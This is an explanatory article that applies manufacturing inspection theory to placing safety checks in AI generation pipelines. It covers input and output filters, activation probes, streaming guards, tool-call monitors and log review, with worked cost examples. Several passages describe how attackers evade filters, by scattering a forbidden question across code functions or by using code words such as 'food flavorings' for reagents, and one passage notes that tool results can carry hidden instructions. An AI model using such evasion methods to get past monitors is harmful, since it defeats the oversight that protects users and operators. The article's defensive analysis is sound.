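# Where to Place Safety Checks in an AI Generation Pipeline: An Analysis with Quality-Inspection Theory

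## The steps from request to answer, and where a check can sit

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, one small piece at a time. Most requests are harmless, but some lead to answers that nobody should receive, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. A model with access to files or payments can also take a damaging action. The companies that run these models therefore add checks, which are automatic or human tests at one point of the system. A check can test the request before the model starts, monitor the text as the model writes it, test the finished answer, or review the logs a week later. Each check costs money or takes time, and each makes mistakes, so an operator has to choose the placement of the checks, meaning the points where they run, and how strict they are.

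Factory managers face a similar choice when they decide after which production stages to inspect their goods, and operations researchers have studied that choice mathematically since the 1960s. In both settings, a *defect* is a result that should not get out, which for an AI system means a harmful or wrong answer or action. An *escape* is a defect that passes every check. A harmful request only signals a possible defect, because the model may refuse it.

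### One request, step by step

When a user types a question into a chat application, software splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them to the model together with the earlier conversation and the operator's instructions. The model uses all these tokens to compute, layer by layer, long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. It uses the activations to produce the first token of the answer. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process to produce the next one, until the answer ends.

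Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers of its cloud service, gives the total response time as the time to the first token plus the time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens. *ADTGuard* (2026), a paper on checking during generation, reports that with a 1,000-token prompt and no check, the first token came after 104 milliseconds (ms) and each later one after about 19 ms. A 512-token answer therefore took 9.6 seconds, nearly all of it after the first token. Chat applications usually stream the answer, showing each piece as it is generated, so users start reading long before the end.

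Some models can also call tools. Instead of answering, the model writes an instruction to search the web, run a program or send an email. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. A model working this way, as an agent, may make dozens of calls before it replies. The operator may keep a log afterwards.

| Position of the check | What it reads | What it can still prevent | Delay for the user |
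|---|---|---|---|
| Request, before the model starts | The request | The whole answer and the cost of writing it | Its full running time, unless it runs alongside the model |
| Activations | The model's internal numbers | Anything not yet written or done | Almost none |
| Partial answer | The text so far, with or without the request | The rest of the answer | Small, if the check keeps pace |
| Tool call, before execution | The proposed action and its context | The action | Its running time, once per call |
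| Tool result, before the model reads it | Text from outside | The effect of hidden instructions on the model | Its running time, once per call |
| Finished answer, before delivery | The whole answer, with or without the request | Delivery, but no action already taken | Its running time, plus the loss of streaming |
| Logs | Many complete conversations | Repetition only | None |

### Before and after the model

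The oldest arrangement puts one filter before the model and another after it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) calculates the user's wait by adding the prompt filter's time, the model's time and the response filter's time, plus two network trips if the filters run on other machines. Each step waits for the one before it, and the user sees nothing until the response filter has finished. The paper cites running times of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for guard models, the language models that serve as filters.

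The design of the check explains much of this wide range. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed several checks on agents acting in a simulated physical environment. Fixed rules took practically no time per task, and a single specially trained model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Checks that called a general model for key steps, or had several models debate, took between 7.6 and 22.8 seconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system whose check must finish in under 100 ms on 90% of calls. Its median time was 19 to 25 ms, because the guard writes only one token and the server reuses its work on the fixed instructions that make up about 93% of what the guard reads. Few users would notice such a check next to a first-token time of 104 ms.

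An operator can also hide the delay of an input check, which reads only the request, by starting the model at the same time. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends making the model wait for the check when starting it would be too costly or risky, and running both at once when speed matters more than some wasted work. The sum given by Khatri and colleagues is therefore an upper figure for systems in which every stage waits for the one before.

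These filters are limited more by what they can read than by their speed. An input check has to predict from the request alone what the model will do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, so that no single fragment looked suspicious. An output check reads only the answer, which can be disguised. Attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the resulting text looked like cookery without that instruction. An exchange check reads the answer together with the request that produced it, so it has the instruction needed to decode the answer.

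### While the model writes

Checking during generation can stop a bad answer early without making the user wait for the full answer. One way is to use an activation probe, a small classifier that works on numbers the model has already computed. The probes that Khatri and colleagues built ran in under 1 ms, compared with 50 to 500 ms for typical generation. The probe and the model run at the same time, so the wait is the longer of the two times, not their sum. Installing a probe requires access to the model's internals.

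The other way is to read the text as it appears. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three timings for the same guard by replaying answers in a simulation. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 sentence-like chunks, and each guard call took 36 ms. Checking once at the end added 36 ms, but gave no verdict until the whole answer existed. Pausing the model to check every chunk added 16 × 36 = 576 ms. The third timing held each chunk back while the guard read it and the model wrote the next. This added 36 ms in total at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because a chunk then takes at least 62.5 ms to write and the guard finishes before the next one is ready. At 320 tokens per second the guard fell behind and the added delay rose to 102.5 ms. These figures measure the delay at the end of the answer. The user also waits for the first chunk to be complete, which takes half a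 second at 20 tokens per second.

So the delay depends on whether the check's step is shorter than the model's. It was shorter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), where the guards decided in 2.4 to 9.5 ms, while a model with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 ms per token and one with 70 billion took 99.2 ms. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) needs 23.7 ms per step when it follows 64 answers at once, which would be fast enough for the larger model but not the smaller. In a real system, some of the check's work may also not overlap with the model's, which adds delay. *ADTGuard* measured about 12% more total time with its check switched on, and the first token came at 127 ms instead of 104 ms.

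An operator that does not want to hold text back can show it immediately and check it afterwards. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this option and warns that inappropriate text may appear before the scan finishes. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* promises that the corresponding option will flag an offending passage within about 1,000 characters, the length of a long paragraph. Such a delay can matter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an output check that scores every token and halts the stream when the score is too high. One attacker appeared to have beaten the system completely, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the check had flagged the output.

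### Around tool calls and in the logs

Text does harm when somebody reads it, but a tool call can do harm as soon as it runs. *MAS-Guard* (2026) lists five kinds of event in an agent that software can intercept: the user's input, the registration of a new tool, the call to a tool, the tool's result and the agent's response. Anthropic places checks at two of these points in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. One scans tool results for hidden instructions before they reach the model, and the other judges each action before it runs. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. In its software, input checks run only on the first agent in a chain and output checks run only on the agent that gives the final output, so both can miss a harmful call in the middle.

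*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that checks after every call noticeably slow the agent. It proposes one check just before the final reply, using the full record of calls and results. That works well for a defect in the reply itself, but it is too late to stop an email that the agent sent ten steps earlier.

A check on the logs runs too late to change the conversations it examines, but it can compare many of them and find a pattern of misuse that no single conversation shows. The operator can then close an account or improve the earlier checks.

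### Errors, thresholds and what happens to a flagged item

Checks go wrong in two ways. A false positive, or type I error, flags something harmless. A false negative, or type II error, passes a defect. Take 100,000 exchanges of which 100 would be defects if nobody checked anything, which is a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose the check has a catch rate of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the defects that reach it, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges. (The figures are invented.)

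| | Defect | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Ten defects escape, and only about one flag in twelve is correct, even though the check wrongly flags just 1% of harmless traffic. If the base rate were ten times lower, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct with the same check, because there would be fewer defects to find.

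Most checks produce a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more defects through. Operators often choose the threshold based on how many refusals they can tolerate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set one threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On the traffic in the table, that rate would allow 100 flags instead of 1,089, and the check would probably miss some of the 90 defects it now catches.

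Checking the same answer repeatedly also gives a check more chances to err. Yu and colleagues counted a safe answer as a false positive if the guard flagged it at any point during generation. Their own guard wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers on average across five benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which was built to judge complete answers, flagged 45% of safe answers on one benchmark when judging unfinished text. Test sets like these contain far more borderline material than ordinary traffic, so false-positive rates in ordinary use should be lower.

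The harm a false positive does depends on the disposition, which is what the system does with a flagged item. It can block the item, repair it, have the model generate a new one, escalate it to a better check or a person, or only log it. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a flagged tool call goes back to the model with the guard's feedback. The model either refuses the task or proposes a new call, which the guard checks again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a mixture of dispositions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. A false alarm that leads to one more attempt does much less harm than one that ends the conversation, so a check with a mild disposition can use a lower threshold for flagging.

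### The same problem on a production line

*Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) surveys the research on factory inspection. In the standard problem, parts pass through a series of workstations, each with its own probability of making a part defective. The manager may place an inspection station after any workstation. Inspecting after every one reduces waste, because less work goes into parts that are already defective, but inspections cost money and slow the line. Inspectors also reject some good parts and pass some bad ones. The manager looks for the placement with the lowest total cost. The number of possible placements doubles with each workstation, so a line of ten has 1,024 and a line of 21 has over two million.

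An exchange between user and model corresponds to a part moving down a production line, the steps of the pipeline (reading, writing, each tool call) correspond to the workstations, and the check corresponds to the inspection station. Refusal is scrap, since it throws away the answer and the computation that went into it. Regenerating or repairing an answer is rework, which can introduce a new defect in either setting. Sending a safe substitute for the answer is replacement. Factory researchers separate internal failure costs, which arise before a product ships, from external ones, which arise at the customer's end. For an AI system, the internal costs include discarded and repeated work, and the external cost is the harm from defects that escape the check.

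An AI pipeline differs from the basic factory model in three ways. Requests can already be harmful when they arrive, whereas the model assumes that parts start out good and become defective at the workstations. Whether a text is harmful can depend on the conversation, so inspecting the text alone may not be enough to tell. Some users also want harmful output and try to get it past the checks.

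## Inspection models that assume perfect checks

The earliest mathematical models of factory inspection assume that inspectors never miss a defect and never reject a good item. No real check is that good, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, and later models build on the results.

### Inspect everything or nothing

*Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) models a single production line with a constant flow of material. Before each operation, the manager can inspect any share of the items, from none to all, and scrap the defective ones. Every inspection costs money, and so does every scrapped item, because the factory loses what it has already spent on it and may have to pay for disposal. *Economic Design of Multistage Systems for Screening Inspection by Attributes* (Adulbhan, 1968) reviews the early models and describes two versions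 of this one. In the first, the factory must reach a required average quality at the lowest cost, while in the second it may ship defective items but pays a penalty for each.

Lindsay and Bishop showed that the cheapest plan is generally to inspect either all items or none at each point, rather than a fraction such as 40% of the items from a fairly reliable machine. Mathematicians call this an extreme-point solution because each variable is at one end of its range.

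The reason is easiest to see when each escaped defect is assigned a cost. Suppose that 2% of the items arriving at one inspection point are defective, an inspection costs 0.3, and removing a defective item saves 20 in later costs. With the other inspection points unchanged, each inspection saves 2% × 20 = 0.4 on average, for an expected net gain of 0.1. This gain is the same for every item, so the manager should inspect all of them. If removing a defect saved only 10, each inspection would lose 0.1 on average and the manager should inspect none. Total cost therefore changes linearly with the share inspected and is lowest at either 0% or 100%. When a plan has partial inspection at several points, the manager can switch each point in turn to full or no inspection, whichever is cheaper, without raising the total cost.

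White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, reached the same result for a factory that works in batches. At each stage the manager can inspect any number of items in the batch, and workers replace the defective ones with good ones, so the batch stays the same size. The costs come from inspection, replacement and undetected defects. Under certain conditions, the best plan inspects either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. Adulbhan objected that the early models make replacement too easy, since a new item has to pass through the same machines and may be defective too.

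The all-or-nothing result depends on total cost changing linearly with the number of items inspected. In *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, a thesis that White supervised, Trippi (1968) expected fixed costs to strengthen the result. A station that costs the same to keep open for ten items as for a thousand is rarely worth opening for ten. But partial inspection can be cheapest if inspectors are scarce and each extra inspection costs more than the last, as with a team of human reviewers who can read only so many conversations a day. It can also be best if the harm per escape grows with the number of escapes.

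The result also doesn't determine how strict an inspection should be. Adulbhan studied products that are acceptable with a few defects. If the finished product may have six, an item with five halfway down the line meets the standard but will probably fail by the end, so it may be cheaper to reject it now. In an example with three inspections, the best limits were zero, four and six defects for a manufacturer using up a fixed stock of raw material. They were three, three and six for a manufacturer that had to deliver a fixed number of products and therefore replace rejected items. So the best threshold for an early check depends on whether rejected items must be replaced.

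### Deming's break-even rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on quality in Japanese industry, reduced the choice for a single check to one fraction. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule as it appears in Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A factory buys parts and builds them into a product. Let *p* be the share of parts that are defective, *k₁* the cost of inspecting one part, *k₂* the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part, and *k* the cost of finding a replacement part. The average costs per part are:

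- with full inspection: *k₁* + *pk*
- with no inspection: *p*(*k₂* + *k*)

The cost of full inspection minus the cost of no inspection is *k₁* − *pk₂*. The replacement cost cancels out because the factory has to replace a defective part no matter when it finds the defect. Full inspection is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than the break-even point, *k₁*/*k₂*, and no inspection is cheaper when *p* is smaller.

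One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the company lost almost $0.30 on every circuit it tested, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would break even if 0.05% of transactions had mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

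The rule makes four assumptions: it considers one kind of part at a time, the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, a product fails that test exactly when the part is defective, and spare parts are available to replace bad ones. In Deming's setting, a defect that passes the first inspection therefore leads to a repair inside the factory and never reaches a customer. Anyone who applies the rule to the last check before delivery has to replace the repair cost with the harm done by a defect that reaches a customer, which is much harder to estimate. Deming (1975) wrote in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the business lost through it. If an estimate of the harm is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the break-even point.

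The rule also needs a stable defect rate. Deming called this statistical control, meaning that results vary only at random, without special causes such as a fault in one machine. A manufacturer can then predict future quality from past results. According to Deming, people have to achieve this state by finding and removing the special causes one by one. For the same reason, SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is under control.

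When the defect rate is not stable, partial inspection can cost less than either of Deming's options. Suppose the television maker's circuits came in batches of 1,000, with invented defect rates of 0.1% in half the batches and 5% in the other half. Testing every circuit would cost $300 per batch, and testing none would cost an average of $765 in repairs. The average defect rate of 2.55% is above the break-even point, so under Deming's rule the company should test everything. But if it tested 60 circuits from each batch and went on to the rest only after finding a bad one, it would spend about $206 per batch. Most of the good batches and fewer than one in twenty of the bad ones would skip full inspection. The sample is worth its cost because it gives information about the rest of the batch, which the straight-line argument does not take into account.

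Trippi wrote in 1968 that evidence from real factories would be welcome. In 1985 Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology in manufacturing, compared Deming's rule with several factory cases. Practice agreed with the rule in those cases, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. A few cases selected by one practitioner cannot show how often the rule would fail elsewhere. Deming also hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but in several of the cases this had not happened after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

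### Eight plans for one line

Deming's rule applies to a single check. When a line has several places for checks, the value of each check depends on the others, as an invented example shows. Three stages cost 1, 4 and 10 per item. Of the good items entering each stage, 5%, 2% and 1% respectively become defective. A perfect inspection costs 0.3 per item wherever it takes place. Inspectors scrap every defective item they find, and each defective item that gets through costs 100.

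With three possible inspection points there are eight plans. The costs in the table are averages per item started.

| Inspect after | Processing | Inspection | Escapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stage | 15.000 | 0 | 7.831 | 22.831 |
| Stage 1 | 14.300 | 0.300 | 2.831 | 17.431 |
| Stage 2 | 14.310 | 0.300 | 0.931 | 15.541 |
| Stage 3 | 15.000 | 0.300 | 0 | 15.300 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 14.110 | 0.585 | 0.931 | 15.626 |
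| **Stages 1 and 3** | **14.300** | **0.585** | **0** | **14.885** |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 14.310 | 0.579 | 0 | 14.889 |
| All three stages | 14.110 | 0.864 | 0 | 14.974 |

Under the best plan, every item goes through stage 1 and the inspection after it, which together cost 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The 95% of items that pass go on to stages 2 and 3 and the final inspection, which cost another 4 + 10 + 0.3 = 14.3 each. The average cost per item entering the pipeline is therefore 1.3 + 0.95 × 14.3 = 14.885.

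Most of the saving comes from the final inspection. Without any checks, 7.83% of items leave the factory defective, at an average cost of 7.83 per item started. A final inspection prevents all of that for 0.3. Earlier inspections can then save only the money that later stages would waste on items that are already defective. An inspection after stage 1 finds 5 defective items in every 100 and saves 14.3 on each, or 0.715 per item started. An inspection after stage 2 finds 6.9 in every 100, because it also catches items spoiled in stage 2. But the factory has already spent 4 on stage 2, so each find saves only 10.3, or 0.711 per item started. Both inspections cost 0.3, so the earlier one saves 0.004 more. If stage 1 spoiled fewer than 4.9% of items, the later one would save more.

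Deming's rule also applies to these inner checks if *k₂* is the money wasted on a defect that passes. Suppose a manager already has a final inspection and works forwards from the start of the line. After stage 1, the break-even defect rate is 0.3/14.3, or 2.1%. The actual rate is 5%, so the manager adds a check. After stage 2, the break-even rate is 0.3/10.3, or 2.9%, but only 2% of items are now defective, so the manager doesn't add a check there.

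Another manager works backwards from the end. With no check after stage 1, the defect rate after stage 2 is 6.9%, well above the break-even point of 2.9%, so this manager adds a check there. A check after stage 1 would now save only the 4.3 spent on stage 2 and its inspection. That raises its break-even point to 7%, and the defect rate of 5% is too low to justify it. Each manager has applied the rule correctly at every step, and no single addition or removal would improve either plan, but only the first manager's plan is the cheapest.

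Choosing the second-best plan raises the total cost only slightly here. Trippi reports a similar result from computer runs, in which suboptimal placement of inspection points had relatively little effect on total quality cost. The size of the effect depends on which costs are counted, though. In the table, final inspection alone costs only 2.8% more than the best plan. But every total includes 13.825 for processing the items that turn out good, which no placement can change. Without this amount, the best plan costs 1.060 and final inspection alone costs 1.475, or 39% more.

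The example also assumes that an inspection costs 0.3 however many kinds of defect the inspector looks for. Adulbhan describes a 1967 model by Pruzan and Jackson in which each operation causes its own kind of defect, and an inspection costs more the longer it has been since the last one. If the inspector in the example needed a separate test for each kind of defect, at 0.3 per test, a single inspection at the end would cost 0.9 per item. The best plan would then be to inspect after each of the three stages, at the same 14.974 as in the table. Adulbhan questioned this way of counting because an inspector who discards an item at the first defect can skip the remaining tests. However, this saves tests only on bad items, and most items are good and have to go through every test.

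### Finding the best plan without listing them all

Lindsay and Bishop found the cheapest plan with dynamic programming, a method that solves the last decision first and uses the answer to solve the earlier ones. Trippi, following another of White's models, treated the task as a search for the shortest route, where the stops are inspection points and the length of each leg is the cost of getting from one inspection to the next. This works because only good items leave a perfect inspection, so the cheapest plan for the rest of the line doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

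In the example, the calculation starts with an item that has just passed inspection after stage 2. The item can go through stage 3 and a final inspection, which costs 10 + 0.3 = 10.3, or through stage 3 and straight to the customer, which costs 10 + 1% × 100 = 11. The next row of the table uses the lower cost, 10.3.

| Last inspection | Next after stage 1 | Next after stage 2 | Next after stage 3 | No further inspection |
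|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 2 | – | – | **10.3** | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| After stage 1 | – | 4.3 + 0.98 × 10.3 = 14.394 | **14.3** | 14 + 2.98 = 16.98 |
| None yet | **1.3 + 0.95 × 14.3 = 14.885** | 5.3 + 0.931 × 10.3 = 14.889 | 15.3 | 22.831 |

The bold figures, read from the bottom row up, give the plan. The cheapest first inspection is after stage 1, and the cheapest next one is after stage 3.

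The table needs nine sums to choose among eight plans, so the method saves no work on a line this short. It does on longer lines, because the number of sums grows roughly with the square of the number of stages, while the number of plans doubles with each added stage. For 21 stages, 252 sums replace more than two million plans. Shetwan and colleagues timed a program that listed every plan. It took 128 seconds for 10 workstations, and they estimated that it would take 180 hours for 20.

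An AI pipeline usually has few enough positions to list every possible plan. Seven positions, each with or without a check, give 128 plans. Allowing a choice of no check, a cheap one or an expensive one at each position gives 2,187, which a computer can still list easily. Finding realistic numbers for the defect rates and the harm is harder.

### Rules of thumb

Managers can use rules of thumb, such as inspecting before a costly stage, instead of calculating where to inspect. Peters and Williams (1984) tested five such rules experimentally in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*. Shetwan and colleagues classify the study as modelling a serial line with error-free inspection, solved by dynamic programming. For each rule, Peters and Williams identified the condition that seems to justify it and examined whether the rule's performance was related to that condition. They found no such relationship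 for several of the rules. Constraints on the production process also affected how well the rules worked.

The three-stage line suggests how a sensible rule can fail in this way. Stage 3 is by far the most expensive, so the rule about costly stages puts a check just before it, after stage 2. Together with a final inspection, this gives the second-best plan. It would be the best plan if stage 1 spoiled 4.8% of items instead of 5%, even with the cost of stage 3 unchanged, so whether the rule works depends on a defect rate that is not part of the rule.

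The measure used to judge such rules also matters. Shetwan and colleagues describe a 1990 simulation by Saxena and others that judged them by how long jobs took to finish. In that simulation, inspection time influenced the choice of rule more than any other factor. Completion time may be a more useful measure than scrap cost for operators of chat systems, whose users wait while a check runs.

In all these models, a perfect final inspection stops every defect, and the earlier ones only save work. An operator whose answers cost very little to generate would therefore need just one check, at the end. This holds only if the last check can still find and stop every defect, and if it makes no mistakes. Trippi gives the example of an assembly that inspectors can easily test until its casing goes on, but not afterwards. Similarly, a check can't stop an email that an agent has already sent. Rezaei-Malek,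 Mohammadi and colleagues (2018) call the assumption of error-free checks unrealistic in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*, although they found it in many models. If the final check misses some defects, an earlier check can reduce the number that get through as well as the wasted work, because fewer defects reach the end of the line.

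## Inspection models with imperfect checks, and a factory test

In the 1970s some operations researchers began to include inspection errors in their models, though many still assumed perfect inspection. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) classifies 58 studies by the errors they allow. Of these, 32 allow no errors, 19 allow inspectors both to reject good items and to accept defective ones, and seven allow only one of these errors. The models describe both human inspectors and machines by their error rates, so the same formulas can describe a language model that checks answers.

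### Good and defective items

Let *G* be the number of good items that arrive at a production stage and *D* the number of defective ones. The stage spoils a share *z* of the good items. An inspector then rejects a share *α* of the good items (type I errors) and passes a share *β* of the defective ones (type II errors), and workers scrap everything the inspector rejects. The numbers that go on to the next stage are:

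- good items: (1 − *α*)(1 − *z*)*G*
- defective items: *β*(*D* + *zG*)

Where there is no inspection, *α* is 0 and *β* is 1. Shetwan and colleagues give a version of these formulas that also covers repaired items. Their formula for defective items contains a misprint that applies the spoilage rate to the good items that the previous inspector rejected instead of those that passed. Their cost formula uses the correct flow.

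Suppose 1,000 good items enter a stage that spoils 5% of them, and the inspector rejects 2% of good items and misses 10% of defective ones. The stage produces 950 good items and 50 defective ones. The inspector passes 931 good and 5 defective items, and rejects 19 good and 45 defective ones, so about 30% of the rejected items are good. If the next stage spoils 2% of good items, it adds 18.6 defective items to the 5 that passed inspection. These figures are averages. Hurst (1973), in *Imperfect Inspection in a Multistage Production Process*, worked out how the numbers of good and defective items vary together from batch to batch when each item's outcome is random.

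The same error rates change the best plan for the three-stage line in the earlier example. Its stages cost 1, 4 and 10 per item and spoil 5%, 2% and 1% of the good items. An inspection costs 0.3 and an escape costs 100. The table gives the cost per good item delivered. Cost per item started would no longer compare the plans fairly, because inspectors now scrap good items and some plans deliver fewer of them than others.

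| Inspect after | Good items delivered per 10,000 started | Escapes per 10,000 started | Cost per good item | Cost if checks were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stage | 9,217 | 783 | 24.771 | 24.771 |
| Stage 1 | 9,033 | 327 | 19.572 | 18.912 |
| Stage 2 | 9,033 | 160 | 17.819 | 16.861 |
| Stage 3 | 9,033 | 78 | 17.806 | 16.600 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 8,852 | 113 | 17.420 | 16.954 |
| Stages 1 and 3 | 8,852 | 33 | 16.959 | **16.150** |
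| Stages 2 and 3 | 8,852 | 16 | **16.865** | 16.154 |
| All three stages | 8,675 | 11 | 16.913 | 16.247 |

With perfect checks, inspecting after stages 1 and 3 was cheapest by a tiny margin. When checks make errors, inspecting after stages 2 and 3 is cheaper. The final inspector misses a tenth of the defective items that arrive, so fewer escape when fewer arrive. Moving the first inspection from after stage 1 to after stage 2 reduces the number arriving from 327 per 10,000 items, which includes everything spoiled in stage 2, to 160.

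Because some defects now get past the final inspection, the cost of an escape also affects how many early checks are worthwhile. With the inspectors in the table, raising the cost of an escape from 100 to 200 makes it cheapest to inspect after all three stages. Per 10,000 items started, the third inspection prevents about five more escapes but scraps 177 good items by mistake. All these figures assume that inspectors miss defects independently of each other, which may not be true of AI checks.

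Errors can also make repeating an inspection worthwhile. If each inspection misses 10% of defects and rejects 2% of good items, two independent inspections together miss 1% of defects but reject nearly 4% of good items. Mandroli and colleagues list six studies in which a manager can repeat an inspection, and all six allow for errors.

### On, off and on again

The shortest-route method for finding the cheapest plan relies on perfect inspections. After an imperfect inspection, the share of defective items depends on the earlier stages and checks, and the best plan for the rest of the line can depend on that share. *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit* (Raviv, 2012) extends the method to lines where defective items go back for rework, but its inspection stations still catch every defect.

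In *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, Eppen and Hurst (1974) solved this harder problem with dynamic programming. They showed that the lowest expected cost at every stage is piecewise linear and concave, so its graph consists of straight segments, each with a lower slope than the one before.

An invented example shows where this shape comes from. Items with a defect rate *p* can go through two checks in sequence. The first costs 0.3 and finds half of the defects, and the second costs 1 and finds 95%. Neither flags good items. Removing a defective item costs nothing, and a defective item that escapes detection costs 100.

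| Plan | Average cost per item | Cheapest when the defect rate is |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100*p* | below 0.6% |
| First check only | 0.3 + 50*p* | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Second check only | 1 + 5*p* | 1.6% to 10% |
| Both checks | 1.3 + 2*p* | above 10% |

Under any fixed plan, a good item has one average cost and a defective item has another, so the overall average is a straight line in *p*. The manager picks the lowest of the four lines at each defect rate, and the minimum of several straight lines is piecewise linear and concave. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) treats the general problem of acting on noisy observations of something hidden. Its proof works backwards from the last decision. The less obvious step concerns the defect rate among items that pass a check, which is not linear in *p* because calculating it means dividing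 by the number of items that passed. The total cost multiplies by the same number, so the division cancels out.

As the defect rate rises in the example, the first check is off, then on, then off, then on again. When defects are rare, the first check is useful on its own because the second is too expensive. At medium defect rates, the second check alone is enough. When defects are very common, the first check is worth using again because it reduces the number that the second can miss. Eppen and Hurst found that the best policy usually has one range of conditions for inspecting and one for not inspecting, but not always.

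The simple pattern can fail when skipping a check leaves later decisions to make. According to *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (2017), the conditions under which stopping is best form a single range without gaps if the cost of stopping is linear. Suppose stopping is best at defect rates of 1% and 3%. At both rates, the lowest possible cost lies on the straight line that gives the cost of stopping. Because the lowest cost is concave, it can't fall below that line between the two rates, so stopping is also best at 2%. In the example, a manager who skips the first check still has to decide about the second, so the cost of skipping isn't a single straight line and the result doesn't apply to it. The last check on a production line does follow the simple pattern, because using it and skipping it each have a straight-line cost, and two different straight lines cross at most once.

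An operator with a cheap filter and an expensive one therefore can't use a fixed base-rate threshold alone to decide whether to run the cheap one, because the decision also depends on what the expensive filter is doing.

### Steady and erratic inspectors

An inspector's error rates may also change from day to day. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, compared "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, with "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. They judged each plan by its cost per good unit accepted by the customer. Under certain conditions, a predictable inspector's error rates strongly affected this cost and the best number and placement of inspections. An erratic inspector's variability had very little effect.

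Simple averaging probably explains this result. An inspector who misses 5% of defects on half of all days and 15% on the others lets through as many in the long run as one who always misses 10%, provided that equal numbers of defects arrive on both kinds of day. If three times as many arrive on the bad days, the average miss rate rises to 12.5%. Variability also matters if two successive inspectors have their bad days together. Two steady inspectors who each miss 10% let through 1% of defects between them, but two who vary together would let through 0.25% on good days and 2.25% on bad ones, an average of 1.25%. Ballou and Pazer's result is therefore a good reason for an operator to measure a check's average catch rate before its fluctuations, but not to ignore fluctuations that several checks share.

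### Defects that only a later test can find

In the models so far, an inspector might miss any defect but has some chance of finding it as soon as it exists. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, studied a Hewlett-Packard plant where some defects couldn't be detected until a later test. Workers soldered all the components onto a board in a single production stage, and three tests followed. The in-circuit test measured each component separately, which made a fault easy to locate, but the surrounding components disturbed the measurements. The functional test fed the board inputs that imitated its working conditions. It could detect subtler faults, such as a poor solder contact, but it needed more skilled staff, who often had trouble finding the cause. The system test came last, after workers had built the board into the finished product.

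Chevalier and Wein give each defect a first stage at which a test can detect it. Every later test can also detect it, though any test may miss it. For the calculation, a hidden defect is equivalent to a new one that appears just before the first test able to find it. The number of detectable defects arriving at a test is the number that got past or skipped the previous test, plus the number that have just become detectable. No test can detect the last group of defects, which can only be discovered at the customer's end.

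A more accurate early test doesn't help with defects it can't detect. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives examples from outside electronics. A step in a mathematical proof may look irregular and still be valid in context, and how a customer reacts to one contact with a company depends on what follows. Similarly, an AI agent's actions may look harmless separately but together leak a confidential file. In such cases a late check is necessary, even if an early one would be easier to act on.

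### The threshold rule

Chevalier and Wein choose both which tests to run and how strict each one should be. A measurement such as resistance contains some error, so it gives only a probability that the component is defective. The factory repairs every board it rejects. A false alarm costs as much as a real repair because most of the money is spent looking for the fault, and technicians have to rule out every possible cause before they can call it a false alarm.

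Suppose that rejecting a component costs *r*. Passing it costs nothing if it is good and *M* if it is defective, where *M* is the marginal cost of sending one more defect on to the next stage. If the component is defective with probability *q*, passing it costs *qM* on average, so rejecting it is cheaper when *qM* is greater than *r*. The cut-off is therefore the measurement at which

*q* = *r*/*M*.

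Deming's break-even rule has the same form, but it applies to a whole supply of parts before inspection, while this rule applies to a single item after its test.

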